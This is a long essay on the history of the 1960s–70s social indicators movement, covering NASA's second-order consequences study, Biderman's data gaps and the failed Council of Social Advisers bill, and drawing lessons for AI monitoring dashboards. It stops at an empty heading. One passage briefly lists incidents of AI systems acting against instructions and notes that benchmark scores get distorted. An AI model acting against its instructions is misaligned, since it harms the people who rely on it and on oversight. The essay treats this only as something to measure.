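# What the history of social indicators teaches about monitoring AI progress

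## Social indicators and the movement that promoted them

A social indicator is a statistic about the condition of a society, such as its crime rate, unemployment rate or life expectancy at birth. In the 1960s and 1970s social scientists and officials, first in the United States and then in Europe, tried to turn such statistics into regular official reports on the state of society, as economists had already done for production and prices. By 1969 the effort had enough followers that the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan wrote of a "social indicators movement". The movement had mostly ended in the United States by the early 1980s, but statistical offices in several European countries continued for decades to publish the national reports it had led to.

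Governments and companies that want to track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose what to measure, decide who publishes the results, and judge what a rise or fall means. The people who built social indicators faced the same choices, often handled them badly, and left a long record of what happened.

### Why an indicator is a stand-in

People often use the word "indicator" for any social statistic. In *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, Clifford Cobb and Craig Rixford (1998) define it more strictly as a statistic that serves as a proxy for something nobody can measure directly. Estes (2005) points out in *Global Change and Indicators of Social Development* that the infant mortality rate directly measures infant deaths, and that analysts also use it as a proxy for the quality of a country's health system.

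For example, no instrument directly measures the health of a city's population. Cobb and Rixford suggest inferring it by asking people how they feel, looking up the incidence of certain diseases, or finding out how much people smoke, exercise and eat fat. Each method assumes a relationship between the number and health, and that assumption can be wrong.

Raymond Bauer, a Harvard professor and a founder of the movement, observed that until the mid-1950s American health statistics mainly tracked deaths and included little on non-fatal illness. *Social Indicators* (Knezo 1973), a review of the field for the US Congress, quotes his warning that "unhealth is not as clearcut a proposition as death". Bauer thought that for some purposes a better measure would be whether people can still carry out their ordinary roles as workers, parents or students. By that measure a man with well-controlled diabetes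 is well, although a count of illnesses would include him.

Asking people how they feel creates other problems. According to the study *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, richer people in Indian surveys tend to report more illness than poorer people, although death rates and life expectancy suggest that richer people are healthier. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 2002 that people who have lived with deprivation may fail to notice or report poor health, because they judge their health by what they have known. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared Indians' reports of their own high blood pressure and lung disease with medical tests on the same people, and found that the reports substantially understated both. But they also note that people's ratings of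 their overall health reliably predict mortality.

Smoking and exercise are even less direct indicators of health. They are thought to affect it, and a population that quits smoking will still suffer the effects of past smoking for years.

An index that combines many measures can still show improvement or decline depending on which measures it includes. The sociologist Kenneth Land built an index of the well-being of American children from 28 yearly statistics in seven areas of life, setting each statistic at 100 in 1975 and averaging the results. The health part of the index fell by about 23 percent between 1975 and 2001. In *An Evidence-Based Approach to the Construction of Summary Quality-of-Life Indices*, Land (2004) shows that without one component, the share of children who are overweight, the health figure instead rose to about 15 percent above its 1975 level by the mid-1980s and stayed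 10 to 15 percent above it.

### Description, explanation and people's own reports

One of two recurring distinctions in the literature is between descriptive and analytic indicators. In their 1972 definitions, which Knezo reproduces, Eleanor Sheldon and Kenneth Land called indicators "descriptive" if they show the state of society and how it is changing, and "analytic" if they are part of an explicit causal model.

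Whether an indicator only describes a problem or helps explain it depends more on how people use it than on the number itself. A table of death rates by neighbourhood is descriptive. In the early industrial period, Louis-René Villermé in France and William Farr in England used such rates to test an explanation. Many people then blamed disease on bad air or on living close to a river. Villermé and Farr found that death rates were consistently higher in the poorest districts with other factors held constant, which pointed to poverty. Cobb and Rixford's review gives a modern example from Honolulu, where residents wondered whether more tourism would mean more jobs. Separate trends for tourism and jobs would not have answered their question. A local indicators project compared the size of the tourist industry with the number of jobs in the region and found that growth in one did not necessarily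 bring growth in the other.

The other distinction is between objective and subjective indicators. Noll's *Social Indicators and Quality of Life Research* defines objective indicators as statistics on social facts that do not depend on anyone's personal evaluation, and subjective ones as measures of how individuals perceive and judge their conditions. Scandinavian researchers long preferred objective indicators. Robert Erikson, the leading advocate of this approach, objected that satisfaction depends partly on what people aspire to, so a satisfaction survey measures how well they have adapted to their circumstances. The American researchers around Angus Campbell held that people should judge the quality of their own lives.

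Neither side could fully separate objective from subjective measurement. People can use an objective indicator only if they first agree on which direction counts as better, which is easy for crime and unemployment but much harder for, say, the age of retirement. The 1968 Swedish survey of living standards avoided asking workers whether they were satisfied, and asked instead about particular features of their jobs, such as whether they had to lift 60 kilograms. But as *Fifty Years After the Social Indicators Movement* (Land and Michalos, 2017) recounts, it also classed noise as intense if the worker called it "ear-shattering", which is a judgement too. Most researchers now use objective and subjective indicators together.

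### From Ogburn to the early 1980s

The movement had a forerunner in *Recent Social Trends* (1933), a report of thirty chapters and more than 1,500 pages. In September 1929 President Herbert Hoover had asked a group of social scientists to examine recent changes in American society, so that their report might "supply a basis for the formulation of large national policies" (quoted in Holcombe's review, *Report on Recent Social Trends in the United States*). William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, directed the research. According to a news dispatch of the time in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, over 500 investigators took part and the Rockefeller Foundation provided the money.

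Ogburn wanted only facts. According to the encyclopedia entry *President's Committee on Social Trends*, he sent out a memorandum promising to block any chapter that contained conclusions or recommendations, and the committee's chairman and vice chairman had to overrule him in several cases. Their published findings went much further than he would have liked, stating that there was "no assurance" that America could avoid violent revolution without better coordination of its social efforts, and that silence is sometimes "not neutrality, but assent". Reviewers admired the scale of the work. Angell (1933), in *Recent Social Trends in the United States*, thought that no civilization had ever taken so complete an inventory of itself. But the work appeared at the bottom of the Great Depression, and Cobb and Rixford judge that it gave little help in understanding or solving the Depression's problems.

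Ogburn's influence lasted through his students, several of whom, including Duncan and Sheldon, led the movement in the 1960s. Economists had meanwhile moved ahead of other social scientists. The American government began measuring unemployment by survey during the Depression, and war production then drove the development of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. By the early 1960s the president had a Council of Economic Advisers with its own annual report, and economists' standing rose again when the 1964 tax cut seemed to work much as their models had predicted. Land and Michalos describe "a feeling of inadequacy, if not envy" among other social scientists.

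Many of the people who envied economists' methods also thought the resulting figures were a misleading guide to how society was doing. Parke and Seidman (1978), in *Social Indicators and Social Reporting*, trace the movement to doubts about equating economic growth with social progress. Noll adds a third source, the confidence of those years that a government with good enough information could deliberately steer society.

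The burst of work began in 1966 with *Social Indicators*, a book edited by Bauer that grew out of a study of the space program's side effects on American life. The Russell Sage Foundation, a private funder of social research, published *Indicators of Social Change* in 1968, and by 1972 there were thousands of articles, reports and books on the subject. The National Science Foundation expected to spend almost $5 million on indicator research in the 1973 budget year. Many researchers and some senators also wanted a social report, a regular official publication that would present and interpret indicators of the state of society.

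Other countries quickly took up the idea and in some respects did more with it. Britain first published *Social Trends* in 1970. According to Noll's list, France followed in 1973, the Netherlands and Norway in 1974, and Denmark in 1976. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, started its own programme in 1970 after its ministers declared that growth was "not an end in itself". It agreed a list of 24 social concerns in 1973, but did not settle on a list of indicators until 1982 or publish a compendium of figures until 1986. At the United Nations, the economist Richard Stone led work on an ambitious system of social and demographic statistics.

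The US government's series of indicator volumes ended after its third issue, around 1981, amid budget cuts, a more conservative political climate and doubts about whether policymakers found the figures useful. Individual agencies kept publishing reports on education, health and crime, but no American counterpart to *Social Trends* survived.

### Cobb and Rixford's twelve lessons

Cobb and Rixford's 1998 review is the fullest attempt to explain what went wrong. Both worked at Redefining Progress, a San Francisco organisation that promoted an alternative to GDP, and they wrote for the community groups that were then starting local indicator projects. They advocated indicators themselves but thought that most earlier advocates had failed.

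Several of their twelve lessons are about the measures themselves. An official number is not necessarily a good indicator, and a group has to decide what to measure before gathering data. An index may matter more as a symbol than as a measurement, and its users should not mistake it for the thing it represents. They also prefer short lists to long ones. Oregon's state benchmarks project began with 158 indicators, grew to 272, and then had to cut the list to 92 to make it usable.

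Cobb and Rixford also argue that no indicator is value-free, because choosing what to count is already a judgement. The first directors of the Massachusetts labour statistics bureau, founded in 1869, set out to show that employers paid workers less than their labour was worth. The governor replaced them after business interests objected. Their successor, Carroll Wright, presented himself as a neutral technician while arguing in public that the facts would prevent labour agitation. Cobb and Rixford call this "pseudo-objectivity" and see the same attitude in Ogburn. They are also sceptical of choosing indicators by consensus, because a set that every participant can accept seldom challenges anything.

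The remaining lessons are about the gap between measuring and acting. Measurement does not by itself bring action, and better information improves decisions less than people expect. Changing the accepted view of what causes a problem is often the first step to fixing it, so one lesson is to look for indicators of causes instead of symptoms. A body that controls resources also gets results more easily. When Santa Monica found that only 15 percent of its municipal vehicles ran on reduced-emission fuels, it could adopt a plan to reach 75 percent because it owned the vehicles.

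Their central claim is therefore that description without a theory of causes rarely leads to action. The best support comes from the local surveys that the Russell Sage Foundation encouraged from about 1910. Citizens' groups carried out more than two thousand, expecting an informed public to demand reform, but the political results seldom matched the organisers' hopes.

Cobb and Rixford's own examples also count against the claim, at least in its strong form. Congress passed the water pollution laws of the 1960s and 1970s largely because of photographs of dead fish, with little measurement and even less theory. Studies in the 1970s reported a causal link between noise and stress, but hardly anyone acted on it. The political scientist Charles Murray's 1984 argument that welfare harms the poor included a causal theory and did change policy, although other scholars disputed his analysis. People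 who already want to act can use a causal theory to decide what to do, and a theory can change opinion whether or not it is right, but it does not reliably make people want to act. Cobb and Rixford also worked from selected cases in other historians' books, and they did not compare how often descriptive and analytic projects succeeded.

Sheldon had answered them in 1970, long before they wrote, when she and Howard Freeman argued that social indicators could not yet copy economics, because social goals were vaguer than economic ones, social problems were less well understood, and the underlying theory was much weaker. Sheldon and Freeman thought it better to collect good data for years and then build theory on it. That was a reasonable position for a scholar, but less useful to an official who had to make a decision that year.

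### What a dashboard for AI might track

A dashboard is a small set of indicators that someone displays together and updates regularly so that others can act on them. One for AI would probably have to cover four things. The first is what frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, can do. The usual way to compare them is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The second is use, such as how many people and firms rely on AI and for what. The third is incidents, such as accidents, crimes committed with AI and cases of systems acting against instructions. The fourth is safeguards, meaning the tests, restrictions and monitoring that companies apply to their models.

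These measures are all proxies, like the health figures. A benchmark score is a proxy for what a model can do in real work. A count of incidents depends on who notices and reports them, much as a count of illnesses depends on who feels ill. Once money or regulation depends on a score, people have reasons to distort it, a tendency known as Campbell's law. AI differs in that developers replace a frontier model within months and often choose which test results to publish, whereas Land could follow American children as a group for a quarter of a century with the same 28 statistics.

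## NASA's study of the side effects of the space program

NASA paid for the study that led to Bauer's *Social Indicators* (1966). Bauer's group concluded that the statistics the United States then collected could not show how the space program was affecting American life, and proposed collecting different ones.

### How NASA came to pay for the study

The law that set up NASA in 1958 required long-range studies of the benefits and problems that peaceful space activities might bring. In November 1959 NASA hired the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, to plan a program of such studies. Michael, Baranson and colleagues (1960), a team that included Bauer, interviewed more than 200 people and presented the plan in *Summary of Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities*. They declined to predict how space activities would affect society, because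 unexpected developments elsewhere could cancel the effect of any one advance. They also thought it impractical to speculate more than twenty years ahead, or perhaps even ten. But they told NASA that one of its most pressing tasks would be to find ways to "detect incipient implications of space activities".

The historian Jonathan Coopersmith describes what happened next in a chapter of *Remembering the Space Age* (NASA, 2008). In February 1962 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Boston, set up a committee on space and society, which won a $181,000 grant from NASA in April. The committee ultimately wanted a permanent system to monitor the important effects of space work and report them to the agencies concerned. James Webb, who ran NASA, wanted space spending to benefit every part of American society, but many of his managers and engineers thought such aims distracted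 them from spaceflight.

Bauer, a social psychologist, led the work in practice but had trouble finding people to do it. When the committee asked sociologists for research proposals in 1962, few responded, and it decided it had to describe the projects in terms they already used. The study took four years instead of the planned two and cost $45,000 more than expected.

### Second-order consequences

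The first-order effects of a space program are the ones it exists to produce, such as a satellite in orbit. Bauer's group called the further effects on people and institutions, many of them unintended, "second-order consequences." For example, when NASA was opening a rocket test site in Mississippi, Robert Brandfon, one of the historians on the project, asked whether it would improve local schools so that it could hire Mississippians or would bring in skilled workers from other states. He also asked how NASA would handle race relations.

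To detect such effects, the group had to measure the ones people had already guessed at, find ones nobody had thought of, and separate what NASA had caused from the other changes of the 1960s.

The study began with *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), edited by Bruce Mazlish of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which looked to the history of the railroad for clues to the effects of space travel. Mazlish concluded that an invention on that scale helps some areas and harms others, and that its effects change as it develops. Two economic historians in the book, Robert Fogel and Paul Cootner, stressed that the railroad's full impact had taken decades to appear. If space travel was similar, a national average taken a few years after the first launches could miss most of the important effects. But most contributors wrote about railroads and added only a few paragraphs on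 space at the end, which the economist Kenneth Boulding compared in a review to the ritual tributes to Marxism-Leninism in sensible Russian books.

The group also commissioned papers on NASA's effects on businessmen, students, engineers, education, labour and the towns near its installations. Bauer, with Richard Rosenbloom and Laure Sharp, published the results in 1969 as *Second-Order Consequences*. Reviewers called the findings "trite and fragmentary", and some critics wondered whether the researchers had grown too close to the agency paying them.

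By then Bauer and his co-authors had explained in *Social Indicators* why direct study yielded so little. According to Knezo's summary, they argued that nobody could establish the effects of space technology, or the successes and failures of other public programs, without better social data. The existing figures were also often too coarse. A national commission on technology complained in 1966 that national averages gave few clues to local problems, and many of the effects Bauer's group was looking for were local.

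### Biderman's count of national goals

Albert Biderman, who contributed a chapter to *Social Indicators*, tested how well existing statistics could track national goals. He took 81 of the goals that a presidential commission had set in 1960 and looked for matching trend figures in two standard reference volumes, the *Statistical Abstract of the United States* for 1962 and *Historical Statistics of the United States*, which covered colonial times to 1957. He found data for 59 percent of the goals, or about 48. Knezo gives his counts for several fields, and the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

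| Field | Goals | Goals with data |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 9 | 9 |
| Health | 10 | 10 |
| Education | 5 | 5 |
| Agriculture | 5 | 4 |
| Arts, science and technology | 13 | 3 |
| All other fields | 39 | about 17 |

The last row includes the democratic process, the status of the individual and living conditions, all of which Biderman found poorly covered. NASA's own field was among the worst covered. A committee studying how the space program was affecting American science or the arts would have found almost nothing in either volume.

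The count overstates how well the data covered the goals, because a goal could pass if any relevant series existed, however badly the series measured it. All five education goals passed, yet Wilbur Cohen, a senior official in the federal Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, wrote in 1967 that practically none of the available data showed what students had learned. All ten health goals passed, although Bauer complained that health statistics had long been mostly about deaths. On the other hand, Biderman searched only two books, so he may have missed figures that agencies published elsewhere. His list of goals also came from a single commission, and a different list would have given a different percentage.

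### Why agencies count what they count

Biderman's explanation was that most official series are by-products of administration. An agency collects the figures it needs for its work, in categories and areas that fit its own laws and regulations. A welfare office, for instance, has to record the people it pays but not the poor people who never apply.

Cohen made the same complaint to the American Statistical Association in 1968, when he headed the department. Most government statistics, he said, "tell us more about the operation of government than the condition of society". Officials knew how many people received public assistance and how much they got, but knew very little about those who managed without it. They knew how many doctors there were, but not how much illness the doctors cured.

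Knezo's review also covers hunger. People often took growth in food stamp plans and school lunch budgets as a sign that the country was overcoming malnutrition. Dr. R. Mendelsohn, who directed community pediatrics at the University of Illinois College of Medicine, told a Senate committee that these figures were misleading. He wanted to compare families inside and outside the programs on infant deaths, children's height and serious infections. The program figures rise whenever the government spends more, whether or not children are better fed.

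This account fits Biderman's results fairly well. Large federal departments dealt with farming, health, education and the economy and needed figures on them, while the government had no arts agency until 1965. The account can also explain the results for science and technology, even though those fields had well-funded agencies by 1960, including NASA. A space agency's records mostly cover contracts, launches and spending. NASA could run its program without knowing how it affected a town or a profession, so it had no administrative reason to find out.

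### Does a gap in the data mean neglect?

A missing series does not prove that officials neglected a goal, because some goals have no agreed measure. Cohen (1972), in *The Quality of Life and Social Indicators*, noted that economists had been developing the concept of gross national product for only about forty years, and thought that generally accepted concepts of the quality of life might take another one or two hundred. In *Social Indicators*, Coopersmith describes a field without consensus on what to measure or on the goals and nature of American society. A statistical office could hardly have published a yearly figure for the health of the democratic process if scholars could not agree on what a healthy one looked like.

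This explains only some of the gaps. *Measuring Progress Towards Social Goals* describes a project that chose about 20 workable indicators, including life expectancy at birth, the number of people with chronic disabilities, the rate of violent crime and the number of people in or near poverty. The researchers had to piece most of the information together because existing statistical systems did not supply it. Those goals had usable measures, but the agencies had not organised their data around them. The same was partly true of learning. Schools constantly tested their pupils, but Cohen could find almost no national figures on the results.

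The space program also shows that a field can have plenty of money and poor data. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Space Exploration and Society*, the nation was then committing "enormous and unprecedented" resources to NASA, but Biderman found figures for only three of the thirteen goals in arts, science and technology. People neglected to ask what the money did. Cohen found it just as incredible that the country spent billions on schools every year without knowing how effective the spending was.

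Cobb and Rixford argue that choosing what to count is already a judgement. If they are right, anyone who finds a gap in data, including in today's public data on AI safety, needs to know whether a workable measure exists and, if so, who would have had to pay to collect it. A gap is better evidence of neglect when a measure exists and the organization that could collect it would prefer not to know the result.

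### What the group proposed, and what NASA did

*Social Indicators* proposed what Coopersmith calls a total information system, which would give "NASA or some similar institution" the earliest possible warning of effects relevant to its mission. The book used "social indicators" to mean any statistic or other evidence that helped people judge where society stood and where it was going in relation to its values and goals. One contributor, Bertram Gross, set out a system of social accounts for the whole nation. The idea was to measure society's condition regularly, so that people could detect changes by comparing new measurements with earlier ones, even if nobody had predicted those changes.

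Better statistics would have helped to find effects that nobody had thought of, but they would not have shown which ones NASA had caused. If engineers' pay rose in a town with a rocket plant, the cause might be NASA, an army contract or a general boom, and a better pay series could not show which. Fogel had come closer to the problem in the railroad book, when he asked whether the space program would raise national income by more than investing the same resources elsewhere. Answering that takes a model of what would have happened without the program, as well as good statistics.

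NASA did not build the system. The Brookings team had advised it to hire at least three senior social scientists, but Coopersmith found that more than forty years later it still had no office for tracking its social effects. He blames both sides. The Academy never had its authors meet NASA's managers to discuss the railroad book, and the book contained no conclusions that a manager could use. A planned fourth volume, apparently a summary of the committee's work, never appeared.

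NASA spent nearly $35 million on studying its impact in its first decade, of which the Academy's project received less than one percent. About half of the $35 million went to tracking and promoting technology transfer, the movement of space technology into civilian industry. Fogel had dismissed the value of such "spinoffs" from the railroad, but NASA ignored him. A later volume of historical studies from NASA (2016) calls spinoffs a "problematic concept" because they may not reflect NASA's most important contributions to science and technology, although they give the agency coherent stories to tell the public.

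Spinoffs suited NASA, as counts of doctors suited the health department, because they came out of the agency's own work and were easy to list. NASA was also choosing how to measure its own effects, and it could hardly do badly by listing spinoffs, which were nearly always good news. A list of useful products leaves out effects such as a town growing too fast or a laboratory losing its engineers to a space contractor.

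NASA did turn to social scientists after disasters. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the social and cultural causes of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the board that investigated the 2003 loss of *Columbia* included or consulted several scholars of the space program. But these were inquiries into past accidents, whereas the 1962 committee had wanted a system for continuous monitoring.

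The Academy's work had more effect outside NASA. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who wrote the foreword to *Second-Order Consequences*, later directed the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created the office in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technologies, and closed it in 1995. *Social Indicators* got good reviews, and MIT Press was still selling it forty years later. Bauer, Senator Walter Mondale and others used the book to argue for a federal council of social advisers and a yearly social report.

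## The American attempt at an official social report, 1966–1981

NASA did little with Bauer's book, but the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare was already working on a similar idea. As Knezo records, President Lyndon Johnson told Congress on 1 March 1966 that he had asked the department to develop "the necessary social statistics and indicators" to supplement the figures government economists already produced. Over the next fifteen years, officials, senators and social scientists tried to turn this request into a permanent report on the state of American society. They produced a short report with a good deal of interpretation, followed by three long books that contained almost none. The Senate twice passed a bill that would have required a report every year.

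### *Toward a Social Report*

The department appointed the economist Mancur Olson to a new post, Deputy Assistant Secretary for Social Indicators. Olson had recently published a well-known book on why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. According to Resources' *Beyond GNP*, leading social scientists served on a panel co-chaired by the Columbia University sociologist Daniel Bell and William Gorham, a senior official in the department. Sub-panels wrote preliminary reports on poverty, social mobility, health, the environment, participation in society, education, and crime.

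The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Toward a Social Report* (1969) came out in January, on the last day of Johnson's presidency. It had 101 pages, excluding front matter, and cost 55 cents. Time's *A Measure of Quality* described it as a "farewell gift" to the incoming president, Nixon.

Olson's group used statistics to argue about how the country was doing, and often chose unfamiliar measures because they thought the usual ones misled people. Figures on medical care showed dramatic progress over the previous decade, but the time an average American could expect to spend ill in bed or in an institution had not changed, which the group blamed on illnesses caused mainly by cigarettes, alcohol and rich food. They suggested that crime might be doing people less harm than before, despite widespread talk of rising crime rates. They pointed out that the share of Americans who were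 married had risen since 1940 despite the worry about divorce, largely because more people were remarrying.

People could check, answer or act on these claims, though they could also dispute any of them. For instance, whether crime does more or less harm depends on how one weighs a murder against a few hundred stolen cars, and social scientists had no agreed way to do that. According to Cobb and Rixford's history, the view behind the report was that an indicator should by definition show whether society is moving in the right direction, and should help people judge whether social programs work.

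Olson's group admitted that their measurements were crude. Bauer told *Time* that social scientists had no common unit like the dollar and no model of society nearly as precise as economists' model of the economy. In a review titled *Toward A Social Report*, Taeuber (1970) noted that the report was brief and concentrated on problems of measurement. Knezo calls the report only a preliminary evaluation of the data and research the government would need.

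The report was meant to be a pilot for a yearly series, but it came out just as Nixon was taking office, and he had not asked for it and had no stake in it. Its one supporter in the new White House was Daniel Patrick Moynihan, Nixon's adviser on urban affairs, who had been a member of the academic group advising Olson. But the department never published a second report. In *An Analytic Framework for Social Reporting and Policy Analysis*, Olson (1970) argued that most federal agencies had their own planning or research staffs, but the president had nobody to study the larger choices facing the country. Olson thought that a presidential staff could gain visibility and influence by issuing annual social reports, although he conceded that the work still lacked a fully satisfactory intellectual basis.

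### The bill for a Council of Social Advisers

Senator Walter Mondale of Minnesota had been trying since 1967 to create such a staff by law. He modeled it on the Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress had created in the Employment Act of 1946. That act had made full employment a national goal, and Mondale wanted Congress to do the same for what he called full social opportunity.

Mondale's article *Social Advisers, Social Accounting, and the Presidency*, written after the Senate first passed the bill, described the council's work. The president would appoint three distinguished social analysts, subject to Senate confirmation, and young social scientists would staff the council. It would continuously monitor the conditions that affected people's opportunities, using a system of indicators it would develop. The president would then have to report every year on subjects such as education,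 health, housing, alienation, political participation, personal safety and social mobility.

| Congress | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|
| 1967–68 | A Senate subcommittee held hearings, but the bill never reached the floor |
| 1969–70 | The Senate passed an amended version on 10 September 1970; the House did not act |
| 1971–72 | The Senate passed it again in July 1972; the House did not act |
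| 1973–74 | Mondale reintroduced it on 4 January 1973, and it did not become law |

Knezo's legislative history credits the 1967 bill to Senator Fred Harris, but Mondale wrote that he had introduced it himself, and Knezo elsewhere says the same. Before first passing the bill, the Senate dropped a proposed joint committee of Congress that would have received the social report, as an existing joint committee received the president's economic report. It also added a new office to help Congress analyse national goals and priorities. Representative Claude Pepper introduced a companion bill in the House in 1969 and again in 1971, but both times it got no further than the Rules Committee.

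Mondale's main argument was that the government kept being surprised by things that social scientists already knew. Researchers had published studies of conditions in Watts, Detroit and Newark before the riots there, but in academic journals that officials did not read. He thought a report in the president's name would get attention that no journal could. This is a fair argument for publicity but a weaker one for new measurements, since by his own account the knowledge already existed. A yearly report might not have predicted the riots either, because many American cities had poor and angry neighbourhoods, and a table of their conditions would not have shown which would riot or when.

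Joseph Califano, who had been Johnson's main domestic policy assistant, gave the Senate a better example in December 1969. In 1965, he said, the department in charge of welfare did not know who was receiving it, and many people believed the rolls were full of men who could work. It took almost two years to get the figures. Of 7.3 million recipients, 3.5 million were children, 2.1 million were women over 65, and only 50,000 were men who could possibly be called able-bodied. Mondale's article puts this last group at less than a tenth of one percent of the total, but it was about 0.7 percent. A simple count, with no theory behind it, was enough to refute a popular belief that affected policy.

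Mondale wrote the most about the Job Corps, a federal program that trained poor young people for work. Congress's auditors had reported that a year's training cost $6,000 to $8,000 per person and that only 65 percent of trainees could be classed as successful. The Nixon administration used these findings to cut the program, and about 17,000 trainees lost their places. Nobody had asked whether other programs did better. When Mondale and his colleagues requested a comparison, the auditors produced a table and noted in a footnote that the data were "not available". It later turned out that JOBS, a program the administration had preferred, succeeded with only 30 to 50 percent of its trainees.

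He concluded that partial measurement can lead to worse decisions than none, because officials punish whichever program has published its results. That is a serious concern for any system in which only some participants report, but it gives the bill little support. A report on the nation's health, housing and schooling would not normally include the success rate of one training program, so the Job Corps needed a fair comparison between programs more than social indicators. The council might have commissioned that comparison, but the Labor Department might have done so too.

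### The objection from two administrations

Officials under both Johnson and Nixon objected to creating a new body for social reporting, not to social reporting itself. According to Mondale, Johnson's administration thought that the budget bureau, the president's economic advisers and Olson's department could do the work between them. It also expected a great deal from a new budgeting system, introduced in 1965 and meant to make agencies analyse their programs more carefully. In July 1969 Nixon's Bureau of the Budget told the Senate that a new council was unnecessary and would duplicate existing work.

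Three days later Nixon created his own body, the National Goals Research Staff, inside the White House. He told it, among other things, to develop and monitor social indicators and to report every Fourth of July. It published one report, *Toward Balanced Growth* (1970), and the White House then disbanded it and passed its work to the new Domestic Council. The New York Times complained that the 169-page report set out neither goals nor priorities. The staff had explained that setting goals was not their job. Frank Popper, a critic of social accounting whom Knezo quotes, noted that the staff had avoided race relations, urban decay and minority dissent, and had discussed the consumer movement without mentioning Ralph Nader, its best-known leader.

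Mondale saw this as proof that social reporting needed a legal basis. Without one, a president could close the office as easily as he had opened it. Mondale added that presidents had opposed other councils and later come to value them. Nixon's administration had resisted a statutory council on the environment, for example, but Nixon praised the law when he signed it and, in Mondale's view, used the council well.

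Creating an office by statute makes it harder, but not impossible, to abolish. Mondale's list of bodies in the president's office includes the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which Congress created in 1958 and Nixon abolished in 1973.

A statute would have done even less to make the report candid. Mondale conceded that nobody would expect the council's conclusions to contradict the president who had appointed its members. He relied instead on requiring the council to publish data from which outsiders could draw their own conclusions, and its members to answer questions in public before congressional committees. Popper's criticism of *Toward Balanced Growth* suggests a weakness in this plan, since a staff can avoid a subject by leaving out the data. Hearings would have been a better protection, because a senator can ask about what is missing. But the senators had already removed from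 the bill the joint committee that would naturally have held them.

### The objection from within the movement

Eleanor Sheldon's objection was harder for Mondale to answer because she was a leading figure in indicator research. She thought social goals and theories were still too vague to support anything like economic policy. Her view had practical consequences once she became president of the Social Science Research Council, a private body that coordinates research across the social sciences, in 1972. That September, the council opened a centre for indicator research with almost $200,000 from the National Science Foundation. According to Cobb and Rixford, the centre promoted basic research and advised against even a yearly social report.

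Sheldon and Kenneth Land had set out four conditions an indicator would have to meet before anyone could safely use it for policy. People would have to agree that it reflected the problem, the data would have to fit an account of what caused the problem, there would have to be a stated goal to measure progress against, and the indicator would have to point to a remedy. Almost no indicator in 1972 met all four, and Sheldon and Land thought researchers were only beginning to build causal models in a few areas such as education.

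Mondale replied that *Toward a Social Report*, though rudimentary, showed that the country could begin whenever it was ready. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences and the Social Science Research Council had proposed a compromise in 1969, before Sheldon took over, but nobody carried it out. Scholars outside the government would have prepared an annual report with federal money, and a Council of Social Advisers would have followed. This would have tested the report before anyone had to defend it politically, and it would have protected its authors from the White House.

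The history of economics offers some support to both sides. Economists had developed national income accounts before Congress gave them a council in 1946, whereas the social scientists wanted the council first. But Mondale thought that yearly hearings on the president's economic report had improved economic analysis, and a social report might have done the same for sociology. Sheldon's conditions were also very demanding. The government published a price index even though economists still disagreed about the causes of inflation. Califano's welfare count was useful, though it too would have failed her test because it contained no causal model.

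The political scientist Peter Henriot had a different doubt: better information might make little difference. He wrote that Chicago had put its public housing where it did because of political pressure against spreading it around the city, and that no amount of data on the social costs was likely to have changed that. Cobb and Rixford later found something similar, that measurement does not by itself bring action. The Chicago case does not show that data never matter, because the city's politicians had strong reasons to resist that officials elsewhere may not have.

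It is unclear how much any of these arguments affected the bill's fate. The House record shows only that the Rules Committee took no action on it. But the opposition of two presidents' budget officials and the reluctance of prominent researchers gave representatives little reason to push for the bill.

### *Social Indicators, 1973* and its two successors

While the bill was stalled, the government began a series of its own. Nixon had asked the Office of Management and Budget, formerly the Bureau of the Budget, to prepare a volume of indicators. Knezo, writing in February 1973, expected it early that year. She described it as a kind of dictionary that would recommend indicators for agencies to collect and use to judge their own programs.

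The Office of Management and Budget's *Social Indicators, 1973* came out about a year late. Sources disagree on the date, partly because of the title. One library record gives 1973, but the government's own catalogue of publications lists the book under 1974. Time's *Mixed Report on Progress* announced its release "this week", and Science News ran a feature on it in its 2 March 1974 issue, so it almost certainly came out in early 1974, most likely in February.

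The 258-page paperback, full of coloured charts, covered health, public safety, education, employment, income, housing, leisure and population. Several subjects that Olson's group had given chapters to, including social mobility, the physical environment, and participation and alienation, were no longer main headings. The environment may have been dropped because it had its own council and annual report by then. But Sheldon and Land had predicted in 1972 that government agencies would not be interested in producing subjective or politically sensitive indicators, and alienation is both. The later volumes did bring back figures on mobility, voting and volunteer work.

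Time's summary gives a good idea of the report's contents. The share of families in officially substandard housing fell from 48.6 percent in 1940 to 7.4 percent in 1970. The share of people afraid to walk alone at night rose from 34 percent in 1965 to 42 percent in 1972. The death rate for nonwhite men rose from 1,211 per 100,000 in 1960 to 1,251 in 1971, while the rate for everyone else fell slowly. The compilers offered no explanation for the rise, though it was surely one of the most important findings in the report. They left all judgements to the public and to experts, and asked readers to send in comments and corrections.

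Olson's group would have handled the death rate differently, probably by asking which causes of death were rising, whether the population had aged, and what the government could do about it. Their answers might have been wrong, but they would at least have given health officials something to consider.

Cobb and Rixford attribute the lack of interpretation to political pressure within the Nixon administration. That may be true of the first volume, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Nixon resigned in August 1974 and the second and third volumes, published in 1977 and around 1981, followed the same approach. The second volume, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Social Indicators, 1976* (1977), was 564 pages, more than twice as long as the first, and responsibility for the series had moved away from the budget office.

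At least two other things kept interpretation out. First, many of the researchers the government might have consulted shared William Ogburn's belief that a social report should give the facts and leave out opinions. Sheldon, who had inherited this approach, wanted good descriptive data before anything else. Second, the statisticians who compiled the books worked for the executive branch, and calling a trend bad would often have meant criticising a program their superiors were defending. Charts without comment were much safer. They also looked neutral, although the compilers had still chosen which eight subjects to cover and which trends to plot.

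### Who used the first volume

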